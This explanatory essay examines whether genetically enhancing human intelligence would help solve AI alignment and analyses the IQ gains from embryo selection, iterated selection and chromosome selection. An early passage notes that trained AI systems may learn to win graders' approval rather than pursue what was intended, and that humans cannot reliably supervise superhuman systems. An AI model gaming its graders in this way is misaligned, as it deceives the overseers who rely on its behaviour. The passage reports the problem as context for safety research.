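# Would biologically enhanced human intelligence ease or worsen the AI alignment problem?

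## What is the proposal, and why would smarter people matter to AI alignment?

Human intelligence enhancement, also called human intelligence amplification (HIA), means any biological method that raises a living person's intelligence or the expected intelligence of a future child. The proposed methods are mostly genetic. Parents who conceive through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted IQ, and a few start-ups hope to edit embryos' DNA. Over the past fifteen years or so, a small group of people worried about advanced artificial intelligence has come to suspect that the central safety problem of AI is too hard for any researcher now alive, but that enhancement could produce more capable researchers who might solve it. Critics reply that such people would arrive too late, that genetic methods will not produce them, or that they would themselves be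 dangerous.

### The alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value, above all when the systems are more capable than people. It arises because engineers train a very large network on examples, then reward it for outputs that human graders approve or that pass automatic tests, instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. The system may learn to do what the graders wanted or only to get their approval, and its behaviour can look identical in both cases. Examining the system's internal workings helps only partly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, conceded in April 2025 that developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms well enough to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out (in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, 2026).

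This gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because a grader can't find the flaw in an argument they can't follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, pointed out that current techniques depend on human supervision, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise superhuman systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.)

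The argument for solving alignment before superhuman AI exists goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts his 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then leave human intelligence far behind. In most engineering, people can learn from early failures. If a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge stands. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) calls AGI a one-shot problem, because a first attempt that goes badly enough leaves nobody to make a second. Many people in AI reject this picture. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the safety community has no standard argument or single text to which a critic could respond. Anyone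 who agrees with them has little reason to want enhancement for the sake of alignment, whatever its other merits.

### The proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, would prefer to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can solve the problem. Many AI researchers who find alignment daunting hope instead to build an AI just capable enough to solve it for them. MIRI thinks this will fail. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI able to solve what defeats the best human researchers would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check whether its answer was safe.

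MIRI argues that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution to alignment from an attractive mistake, though it does not regard the problem as impossible. It compares them to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though believing this ought to feel different from knowing how to do it. The alchemists survived their errors because those errors could not end the world. Albert Einstein, by contrast, arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about a few early hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. MIRI suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations so dependably that when they expected an idea to work, it would work.

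That is a conjecture, since no such people have ever existed. MIRI calls the plan very uncertain and makes it conditional on a halt to frontier AI development. It asks mainly for more investment and exploration. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds some less direct benefits. Smarter people might write better treaties and policies even if they never solved alignment, and rapid human progress in medicine and science would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. The same page describes "one or two steps beyond Einstein" as a modest improvement, though no clinic offers anything close to it.

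### Where the idea came from

The proposal builds on older ideas. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test", a challenge to people who object to cognitive enhancement. Under this test, anyone who thinks that raising a trait would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If not, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Benson-Tilsen later applied the test to AI risk. He argued that since hardly anyone thinks making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, making it more intelligent probably would, though he grants that this is not proof.

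Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) that people overestimate how well they understand AI and so misjudge its dangers, an earlier form of the alchemy comparison. He was also wary of tampering with minds at that stage, as his January 2009 essay "Growing Up is Hard" shows. The essay is among the oldest entries in *Intelligence amplification*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place. By July 2011 another contributor, Wei Dai, had set out the whole strategy there. He suggested that cloning or embryo selection could produce more people of von Neumann's ability, and that humanity might try to delay AI until they had grown up.

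Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a much wider readership. He thought cognitive enhancement would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner, but also that smarter people would be better able to foresee its dangers and control it. He leaned towards thinking the second effect mattered more. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, expected enhancement to do more harm than good. He relied largely on Yudkowsky's argument that faster economic growth raises AI risk by leaving less time for safety work. MIRI has since come to favour enhancement. Benson-Tilsen cites Yudkowsky's advocacy as one of his reasons for working on it. Yudkowsky now treats enhancement as a leading way out of the alignment problem, perhaps the main one, once a fragile delay in AI development has provided some time.

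According to Mother Jones, Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI, concluded that he was not smart enough to solve alignment, and came to doubt that anyone was. In October 2024 he published *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares the options. He repeatedly labelled the numbers in its summary table as made up. Late that year he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is not connected to UC Berkeley and advocates editing the genes of human embryos.

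Others came to the same view through biotechnology. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who founded the gene-editing company Bootstrap Bio, wrote in 2023 that everyone's lives depended on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians could work out how to control AI. Their company has since closed for lack of money. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), a technical roadmap for large-scale heritable editing, became one of the most popular posts on the subject. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set aside $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and described intelligence enhancement in particular as a way for people to keep pace with AI. The fund expected to give away $20–40 million across all its programmes that year, so even a sympathetic donor planned to spend only a small share on enhancement.

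### IQ, g, heritability and polygenic scores

Claims about enhancement nearly always use IQ points. Test designers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two SDs above average. About one in 740 scores above 145, and about one in 32,000 scores above 160. Beyond that, there are too few people to calibrate a test, so a figure such as "IQ 200" is an extrapolation.

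IQ tests are useful because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern general cognitive ability, or *g*. An IQ score measures *g* with some error, so an enhancement method could raise test scores without raising *g*.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. It describes a population in particular circumstances, not how much of any one person's intelligence comes from genes, and it can change when schooling or nutrition changes. Twin studies commonly estimate the heritability of adult IQ at half or more. Methods that measure DNA directly give lower estimates. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Gwern Branwen, 2017) pooled such studies and found that common single-letter DNA variants could account for at least 33 per cent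 of the variance in the intelligence scores then available, and at least 44 per cent if researchers tested people more carefully.

To use any of this, a clinic needs a prediction for a particular embryo. Researchers first compare the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results or schooling and estimate the effect of each variant, which is almost always tiny. A polygenic score adds those effects up:

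score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is that variant's estimated effect. These estimates, and therefore the score, partly reflect home environment rather than biology, because children who inherit favourable variants also tend to grow up with parents who carry them, in homes that differ in other ways. One couple's embryos would share a home, so the couple needs to know how well the score predicts differences between siblings. This within-family prediction is usually less accurate than prediction among unrelated people.

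*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born after polygenic selection. Other firms now sell IQ predictions, but the expected gain from choosing among a handful of embryos is only a few points. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points or more. That would raise a child with an expected score of 100 to between 130 and 150, and a child with an expected score of 130 to at least 160, a level that naturally occurs in about one in 32,000 people or fewer. Gains this large would require methods that do not yet exist for human use.

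Supporters of the alignment plan want large gains in intelligence at the top of the range. When Benson-Tilsen pitched enhancement to the effective altruism movement in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter replied that a charity removing lead from the environment could raise IQ for under a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen called that fantastic if true, but he wanted many more "very very smart people" because he thinks humanity needs new ideas most. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* answers those who would start small that the hard part is finding any method with a good claim to raise general intelligence, and that such a method can probably be developed into a strong one.

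He prefers genetics because of a similar judgement about feasibility. Nobody understands what limits human thinking well enough to design an improvement to the brain, such as an implant or new tissue. Genetic methods don't require this understanding because they copy variants already associated with higher ability in living people. However, they help only future children.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) that IQ leaves out much that alignment might need, including wisdom, strategic ability, empathy, sanity and the capacity to reflect on one's own thinking. He focuses on IQ because it is much easier to measure, and therefore to increase. This fits poorly with MIRI's account of what is missing. The alchemists' problem was self-deception, and IQ tests don't measure how confident people are in their own theories.

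### What the answer depends on

Whether enhancement would ease or worsen the alignment problem depends on four unknowns. The first is the size of the gain, since a few IQ points would hardly change who can do alignment research, while 40 might. The second is timing, because a child conceived today will not be a working scientist until around 2050. The third is what enhanced people would choose to work on. The abilities that suit someone to alignment also suit them to capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful and can pay very well. The fourth is whether they could be trusted, which matters more as the gain grows, since people able to solve a problem that nobody else can follow would also be hard for anybody else to check. A good answer to one of these does not make up for a bad answer to another, so even brilliant researchers would contribute nothing to aligning superhuman AI if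 they came of age after it arrived.

The main parties disagree about which of these is decisive. MIRI considers enhancement one of the most hopeful routes to a solution, provided the AI race stops first. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would probably lower the risk even without a guaranteed pause, but has also published the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that a population of greatly enhanced people would pose a worse alignment problem than AI does.

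Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that selecting embryos to get clever children is currently "pretty impossible". In the same article, Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing specialist at Berkeley, accused the embryo-editing companies of talking about disease while pursuing "baby improvement". According to *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* (2025), Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard Medical School, thinks the demand for IQ screening reflects a belief among successful people that they owe their position to "good genes". In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo (2026) worry less about AI than about the clinics, which they consider dangerously underregulated.

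## How much can choosing among embryos raise intelligence today?

A couple with ten usable embryos can expect their child to score between 2 and 7 IQ points higher if they transfer the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence instead of picking one at random. The range is wide because geneticists disagree about how well polygenic scores predict differences between siblings. Few couples have ten usable embryos, and many transfers fail, so the usual gain is smaller, and even 7 points is far from strong enhancement.

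### How parents come to choose

Embryo selection begins as ordinary IVF. Hormone injections make many eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects them, and an embryologist fertilises them in the laboratory. Over the next week, many embryos stop developing. The embryologist takes a few cells from each surviving embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta, and freezes the embryo while a laboratory reads the cells' DNA. Clinics already use such biopsies to look for abnormal numbers of chromosomes and single-gene diseases. For polygenic selection, a company uses the same DNA data to calculate a polygenic score for each embryo and sends the scores to the parents. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic thaws it and transfers it to the womb.

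According to Michigan Public (2026), Orchid Health calculates only health risks, Herasight also predicts height and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. Komando (2026) reported in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that Nucleus accepts data on up to twenty embryos and reads more than seven million positions in each one's DNA. Screening doesn't change any DNA. Parents can only choose among the embryos that their own eggs and sperm produced, so the gain depends on how much those embryos differ and how well the score detects the difference.

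### Deriving the expected gain

The sensible comparison is with a random embryo from the same couple, because that is roughly what the parents would get without the score. The expected gain over that embryo is:

gain in IQ points = 15 × r × 0.71 × k(n)

The term k(n) is how far the highest of n embryos' scores is expected to lie above the average, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, k(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

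The formula includes 0.71 because one couple's embryos vary less than the general population does. About half of a population's genetic variance is among children of the same parents. A standard deviation (SD) is the square root of a variance, so the SD among siblings is √½, or about 0.71, of the population SD. The best of ten embryos therefore scores 0.71 × 1.54, or about 1.1 population SDs, above the couple's average. This slightly overstates the gain for parents who are genetically similar, since their embryos vary less.

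The remaining terms convert a difference in score into a difference in intelligence. The term r is the within-family correlation between score and intelligence. When one sibling's score is one population SD higher than another's, that sibling's intelligence is on average r SDs higher, and each SD is 15 IQ points.

Herasight's scientists published an estimate of r = 0.45 in 2026, which gives a gain of about 7 points when choosing among ten embryos (15 × 0.45 × 0.71 × 1.54). Sasha Gusev, the Harvard geneticist, had earlier put the limit for any score of this kind at 0.37, which gives about 6 points. Existing scores at the time reached about 0.22, which gives about 3.6 points.

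| Usable embryos | k(n) | Gain if r = 0.22 | Gain if r = 0.37 | Gain if r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 15.5 |

Adding more embryos brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to twenty adds less than 2 points even with the best score, and doubling the gain from ten takes about a thousand. A gain of 30 points, the lower edge of strong enhancement, would take several billion embryos at an r of 0.45. Improving the score helps more than adding embryos, because the gain is proportional to r.

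The formula also explains the companies' advertised ranges. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* put the gain from using Herasight's IQ predictor at 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos. At an r of 0.45, the formula gives a gain of about 6 points with six embryos and about 9 with twenty.

These estimates assume that every embryo counted could become a child. In a press release, Nucleus Genomics acknowledged that many embryos become unviable within days of fertilisation, leaving parents with few to choose from, and that most women go through three to six IVF cycles before they have a baby. Transfers can also fail, and parents then move to the next-best embryo. If each transfer has an even chance of success, the expected gain falls from about 7 points to about 5 with ten embryos, and from between 5 and 6 to about 3 with five. A couple with only one or two viable embryos has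 almost no choice, however good the score.

### Early estimates and Gusev's ceiling

In an influential early study, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos using the polygenic scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 centimetres of height. They also studied 28 large families with adult children and found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them.

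Parents who select for intelligence should expect similar surprises, since IQ is harder to predict than height. Siblings typically differ by 12 or 13 IQ points, so an average advantage of 7 points leaves much to chance. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, the top-scoring embryo of ten would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling roughly two times in three.

Better data have improved polygenic scores since 2019, but a score can never predict more of a trait than the variants in it account for, as Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Geneticists can therefore estimate how well a perfect score would work before anyone has the data to build it. A large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022) attributed about 14 per cent of the variance in IQ to common variants, so a perfect score based on those variants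 would have a correlation of about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with IQ. Gusev simulated 100,000 families, each using a perfect score to choose among ten embryos, and found an average gain of about 6 IQ points.

The scores that existed when he wrote explained only 4.9 per cent, enough for a gain of about 3.5 points. By comparison, he noted, when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average. He also doubted that better algorithms would help much, because machine-learning methods had not beaten much older statistical techniques at predicting traits from DNA.

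### Herasight's test on siblings

In 2026 Herasight's scientists reported a score that appears to exceed Gusev's ceiling. They built it mainly from the UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. About 182,000 of the people in their data had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The scientists combined those results with published genetic data on related traits. Such scores commonly include data on years of schooling, but the scientists left them out because they predict differences between siblings poorly.

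They also left the database's siblings out of every step of building the score, so that they could test it on people whose data had not shaped it. Across 4,642 sibling pairs, each extra SD of the score went with a test result 0.41 SDs higher. When they compared people only with their own siblings, the figure fell to 0.36, nearly nine-tenths of its original size. In 736 pairs of American siblings and twins aged nine or ten from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, the same comparison lowered the figure from 0.38 to 0.36.

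The sibling figure is the "direct effect", which is what matters for choosing an embryo. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a variant at random. Siblings also share their ancestry and their parents' income, so neither can explain why the sibling with the higher score does better.

On its own, a direct effect of 0.36 would give a couple with ten embryos a gain of just under 6 points. Herasight arrives at 7 by correcting for error in the tests:

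corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in results that reflects a stable ability instead of luck on the day. The UK Biobank test has only thirteen questions and takes a few minutes. When people took it twice, their results correlated at 0.61. Correcting for this means dividing the observed 0.355 by the square root of 0.61, which is 0.78, and gives 0.46. The American children took ten tests with a combined reliability of 0.80, so the same correction raised their figure only to 0.41. Pooling the two samples gave 0.45.

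The correction is legitimate for this purpose, because parents care about a child's actual ability and a noisy test understates the score's effect on it. But the result depends on the reliability figure. The scientists' own estimate, from nearly 30,000 UK Biobank volunteers who took the test twice, was 0.65, which would lower the corrected effect from 0.46 to 0.44. A short test may also measure some narrow skill consistently without measuring *g*. To check for this, the scientists estimated *g* from several tests and found an effect of about 0.44 in both samples.

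The correction also explains the apparent conflict with Gusev, whose ceiling is uncorrected. Before correction, Herasight's score explains about 13 per cent of the variation in test results, just under Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent. If the tests behind his figure were as noisy as the UK Biobank's, correcting them would raise the ceiling to about 23 per cent, and the best possible gain from ten embryos to nearly 8 points. The two estimates are therefore compatible. It is still surprising that a score comes so close to the ceiling, which may mean that the ceiling is too low. Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) used whole genomes to estimate that common and rare variants together account for 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. If all of that held between siblings, a perfect score would be worth 9 or 10 points with ten embryos.

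No outside scientist can check how Herasight built its score. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the full method. The company declined on commercial grounds, and one reviewer then strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The editors published it with a note that, without those details, nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. They judged that other scientists could verify the remaining findings. The paper also includes a second score made from public data, which likewise lost little of its effect when siblings were compared. Every author worked for Herasight and owned shares in it.

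The 7-point figure also applies only to couples of European ancestry, because variants that mark a useful stretch of DNA in one population often mark it less well in another. Among the American children, the score kept 89 per cent of its effect in Hispanics, 66 per cent in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, although only 136 children were in the last group. At those rates, choosing among ten embryos would add about 5 points for an African American couple and a little over 4 for an East Asian American couple.

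A gain in predicted IQ translates into modest differences in adult life. Researchers found that British people whose score was one SD higher than their sibling's had, on average, 0.15 SDs more education and 0.10 SDs more family income. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 SDs, so a family could expect differences of roughly that size. The researchers found no link between the score and general happiness.

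### The dispute over within-family prediction

A team at King's College London got much less encouraging results from the Twins Early Development Study, which has followed twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. The team used non-identical twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but take every test at the same age. On average, about 1,060 pairs had results for general ability at each age.

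| Age group | Correlation among unrelated people | Correlation within twin pairs | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Adolescence | 0.25 | 0.13 | 52% |
| Early adulthood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |

About half of the correlation disappeared. The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it fell by more, from 9 per cent among unrelated young adults to just over 2 per cent between twins. At a correlation of 0.15, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.4 IQ points before any correction for test error. When the team ran the same analysis on adult height, 87 per cent of the correlation remained, so the twin method is unlikely to explain the loss.

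The missing half reflects what siblings share, which is partly their home and partly the result of well-educated people tending to have children with each other. When the King's team adjusted for family income and parents' education and jobs, the share that remained within families rose from 57 to 78 per cent, averaged over all the cognitive and educational measures. The shared part helps to predict which children in a population will struggle at school, so the team objects to calling it "bias", but it doesn't help a couple compare their own embryos.

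Predictive power shows a similar drop for years of schooling. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that the latest genetic score for education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings.

The difference between the two studies of general ability is unlikely to be due to chance. If the young adult twins had kept the same share of the correlation as Herasight's British siblings did, their figure would have been about 0.26, nearly three standard errors above the 0.15 that the King's team observed. The quality of Herasight's score can't easily explain the difference either. A more accurate score should raise both correlations, and Herasight's public score drew on the same large study of intelligence that the King's team used. The remaining possible explanation is that the samples differ. The twins represent British families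 of their generation fairly well, whereas UK Biobank volunteers are older and better educated than average. Herasight's scientists argue that this kind of volunteering should, if anything, make the direct effect look smaller than it is.

Running Herasight's score on the British twins could help settle the matter, but the company would first have to release the score. Until then, a couple could reasonably assume something in between. If the corrected correlation of 0.52 that Herasight found among unrelated people fell by half within families, as in the twin study, choosing among ten embryos would add a little over 4 IQ points.

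Gusev raises a more basic worry about these numbers, concluding that the data contain some form of confounding that nobody yet understands. When Young and colleagues (2022) separated the direct effects of variants on cognitive ability from the effects associated with the parents, the correlation between the two was −0.59. This would mean that variants that help a child who inherits them tend to do harm when the parents carry them, which Gusev does not believe is literally true. The team tried to explain the correlation by the way volunteers select themselves into the UK Biobank, but simulations of strong selection produced only about half the effect.

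He also cites evidence that genetic scores predict education and IQ less well among people of higher social status, perhaps because good schools help struggling pupils catch up. Couples who can pay for IVF and embryo scoring would mostly belong to that group. Herasight looked for the same pattern in about 5,000 American children and found no sign that parental education or family income changed the score's effect.

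### Nucleus and the 14-point gap

Nucleus Genomics published a technical paper on its new Vitruvian models in September 2026. The figure that made headlines was a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, which went through the company's calculations, this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points.

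The arithmetic confirms this reading. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank and reported that the model explained about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44. On a bell curve, the highest and lowest of ten draws are each 1.54 SDs from the average, on average, so the gap between them is about 3.1 SDs. With these values, the gain formula gives about 14 points for ten embryos. The same calculation for five gives about 11, and Nucleus reports 10.8.

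Nucleus therefore offers almost exactly what Herasight offers, but describes it with a number twice as large. Gusev had objected to such comparisons well before this paper appeared, because they don't correspond to any decision parents face. Nobody would otherwise have chosen to transfer the embryo with the lowest score. The 19 per cent also looks corrected for test error, since it is above Gusev's uncorrected limit of 14 and close to Herasight's corrected 21. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the real advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. If that analysis also assumed ten embryos, it implies an r of about 0.3.

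No company has shown that choosing embryos by predicted IQ produces more intelligent children. Every estimate here applies a statistical model of embryo selection to data from people conceived without it. The first baby born after any kind of polygenic selection was announced only in 2021, so direct evidence on adult intelligence is well over a decade away.

### The response of professional bodies

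In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, concluded that polygenic embryo screening has too little evidence of safety or effectiveness for clinics to offer it, even for disease, Radar Digital reports. The society regards selection for intelligence or height as outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has also warned that companies are pressing ahead without proof, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). These objections concern more than the size of the gain. Selecting for one trait can change others, for example, and doctors have no long-term results to reassure parents.

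Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies consider the companies' promises premature and reckless, but that researchers are divided. Hardly anyone in the field now denies that scores can detect some real differences between siblings. Researchers disagree about how large those differences are, and whether an expected gain of a few IQ points justifies selling the service.

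On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several advertising claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The division also thought Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of other predictions, including those of disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reported that in early December the company was still offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

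## Could stronger genetic methods produce people far beyond today's range?

One couple's embryos differ too little for selection among them to produce strong enhancement. Four proposed methods would overcome this limit by breeding, assembling or rewriting genomes. Nobody has used any of them to raise a person's intelligence, so the projected gains come from models that add up the estimated effects of genetic variants.

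| Method | What it would do | What researchers have done | Modelled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated embryo selection | Breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory | Produced mice, but no people, from laboratory-grown eggs | Under 65 IQ points from five rounds, under 130 from ten |
| Chromosome selection | Combine the better copy of each of the parents' chromosomes | Almost nothing | About 25 points |
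| Many-site germline editing | Change hundreds of DNA letters before an embryo develops | Edited one gene in three children, and dozens of sites in cultured cells | 50 points or more from 500 edits |
| Adult brain editing | Change hundreds or thousands of DNA letters in living brain cells | Treated single-gene diseases in other organs | About 6 points with 2023 data, far more with better data |

### Iterated embryo selection

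Iterated embryo selection would work like cattle breeding, except that no generation would have to grow up before the next began. A laboratory would score a set of embryos, keep the best and grow stem cells from them. It would turn these into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and start again. It would implant only an embryo from the last round. Adding embryos to a single round soon brings diminishing returns, but gains accumulate over several rounds because each starts from the best embryos of the one before.

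Carl Shulman first described the method in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. He and Nick Bostrom estimated its effects in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Assuming that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, they calculated that choosing the best of two embryos adds about 4 points, the best of ten adds 11.5, and the best of a thousand adds 24. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add at most 65 points, and ten rounds at most 130. They gave these two figures as upper limits because each round uses up some of the variation that later rounds need.

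A spread of 7.5 points implies a polygenic score that captures half of all the variance in IQ, which means a correlation with IQ of about 0.71. No company has come close to that. Scaling the projections down to more realistic scores gives the following gains, before any allowance for diminishing returns:

| Correlation between score and IQ within families | One round | Five rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
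| 0.71 (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 11.5 | under 65 | under 130 |
| 0.45 (Herasight's estimate) | 7 | under 41 | under 83 |
| 0.26 (if half the predictive power disappears within families) | 4 | under 24 | under 48 |

Ten rounds of selection might therefore produce strong enhancement even with a mediocre score. The dispute over within-family prediction matters much less here than it does for a couple choosing among ten embryos, because a laboratory could make up for a weak score with extra rounds.

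The main obstacle is in vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from other cells. It works in mice, though inefficiently. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan turned cells from the tails of adult mice into stem cells, grew those into eggs in a dish, and produced healthy, fertile pups. Only a few per cent of the embryos survived to birth. In 2023 Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 7 of 630 embryos became pups.

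Progress with human cells has been slower. In 2018 Mitinori Saitou's laboratory at Kyoto University grew human oogonia, the immature cells that develop into eggs. By 2024 it could multiply such cells in enormous numbers, but they still had to mature and go through meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made each egg discard half of its chromosomes. The team fertilised 82 of these eggs. About 9 per cent developed for six days, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also used up a donated egg, so the technique couldn't supply the thousands of eggs that repeated selection might need. By late 2026 nobody had announced the birth of a child from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells.

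Research on laboratory-grown eggs doesn't depend on demand for smarter children, because the start-ups in the field intend to serve people who can't produce enough eggs of their own. *How to Make Superbabies* counted about half a dozen of these start-ups in early 2025, one of which, Conception, had raised $38 million.

Even a cell with the right DNA may not develop into a healthy baby. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm must reset those marks in a particular pattern. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen regards getting the marks right as the main bottleneck for the whole field. Iterated embryo selection would require this reset in every round.

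He also describes a variant that skips the embryos. In iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory would put cultured cells through meiosis, keep the half-genomes with the best scores, fuse them in pairs and repeat. If someone learned to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture, he thinks this could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 SDs in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He estimates a gain of 50 IQ points by assuming that the score explains at least 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which implies a correlation of about one-third. If the correlation were 0.15, as the King's College London team found when comparing young adult twins, the same selection would add about 22 points.

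Parents might not want the result. Crossing one couple's descendants with each other would cause severe inbreeding, so a programme would need cells from many donors. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen points out that the final embryos might hardly resemble any of the original donors, and that crossing them back to the intended parents would undo most of the work. He roughly guessed that the process would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which might make it impractical to run separately for each couple.

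### Chromosome selection

Each parent has 22 pairs of ordinary chromosomes and passes on one chromosome from each pair, more or less at random. An embryo that gets the better copy of one chromosome may get the worse copy of the next, so the differences largely cancel out. Chromosome selection would pick the better copy from each pair, replacing one choice among ten embryos with 44 choices between two chromosomes, 22 for each parent.

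Picking the better copy in all 44 cases would raise the score by about 3.7 SDs, compared with 1.1 SDs for the best of ten embryos. The 3.7 figure assumes that the variants are spread along the chromosomes in proportion to length, and it ignores the pieces that paired chromosomes exchange during meiosis. A gain of that size would add about 25 IQ points with Herasight's correlation of 0.45, or about 14 with a correlation of 0.26. Adding chromosomes from more than two people would raise the limit.

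To do this, a laboratory would have to identify the chromosomes in a sperm or egg without destroying it, and then move single chromosomes between cells. Branwen saw no direct way to do either when he compared the methods. *How to Make Superbabies* suggests using tiny instruments to move chromosomes from several sperm into one egg, but says there has been virtually no research on it. Chromosomes from mature sperm would already carry the right chemical marks, so the method would avoid Benson-Tilsen's bottleneck. The roadmap gives a guess of one year and $1–3 million to find out whether the idea is practical.

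### Editing an embryo at hundreds of sites

Germline editing changes DNA in an embryo, egg, sperm or their precursors, so the resulting person's children can inherit the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He had injected CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, into newly fertilised eggs to try to make the children immune to HIV. Three children have been born from his experiments.

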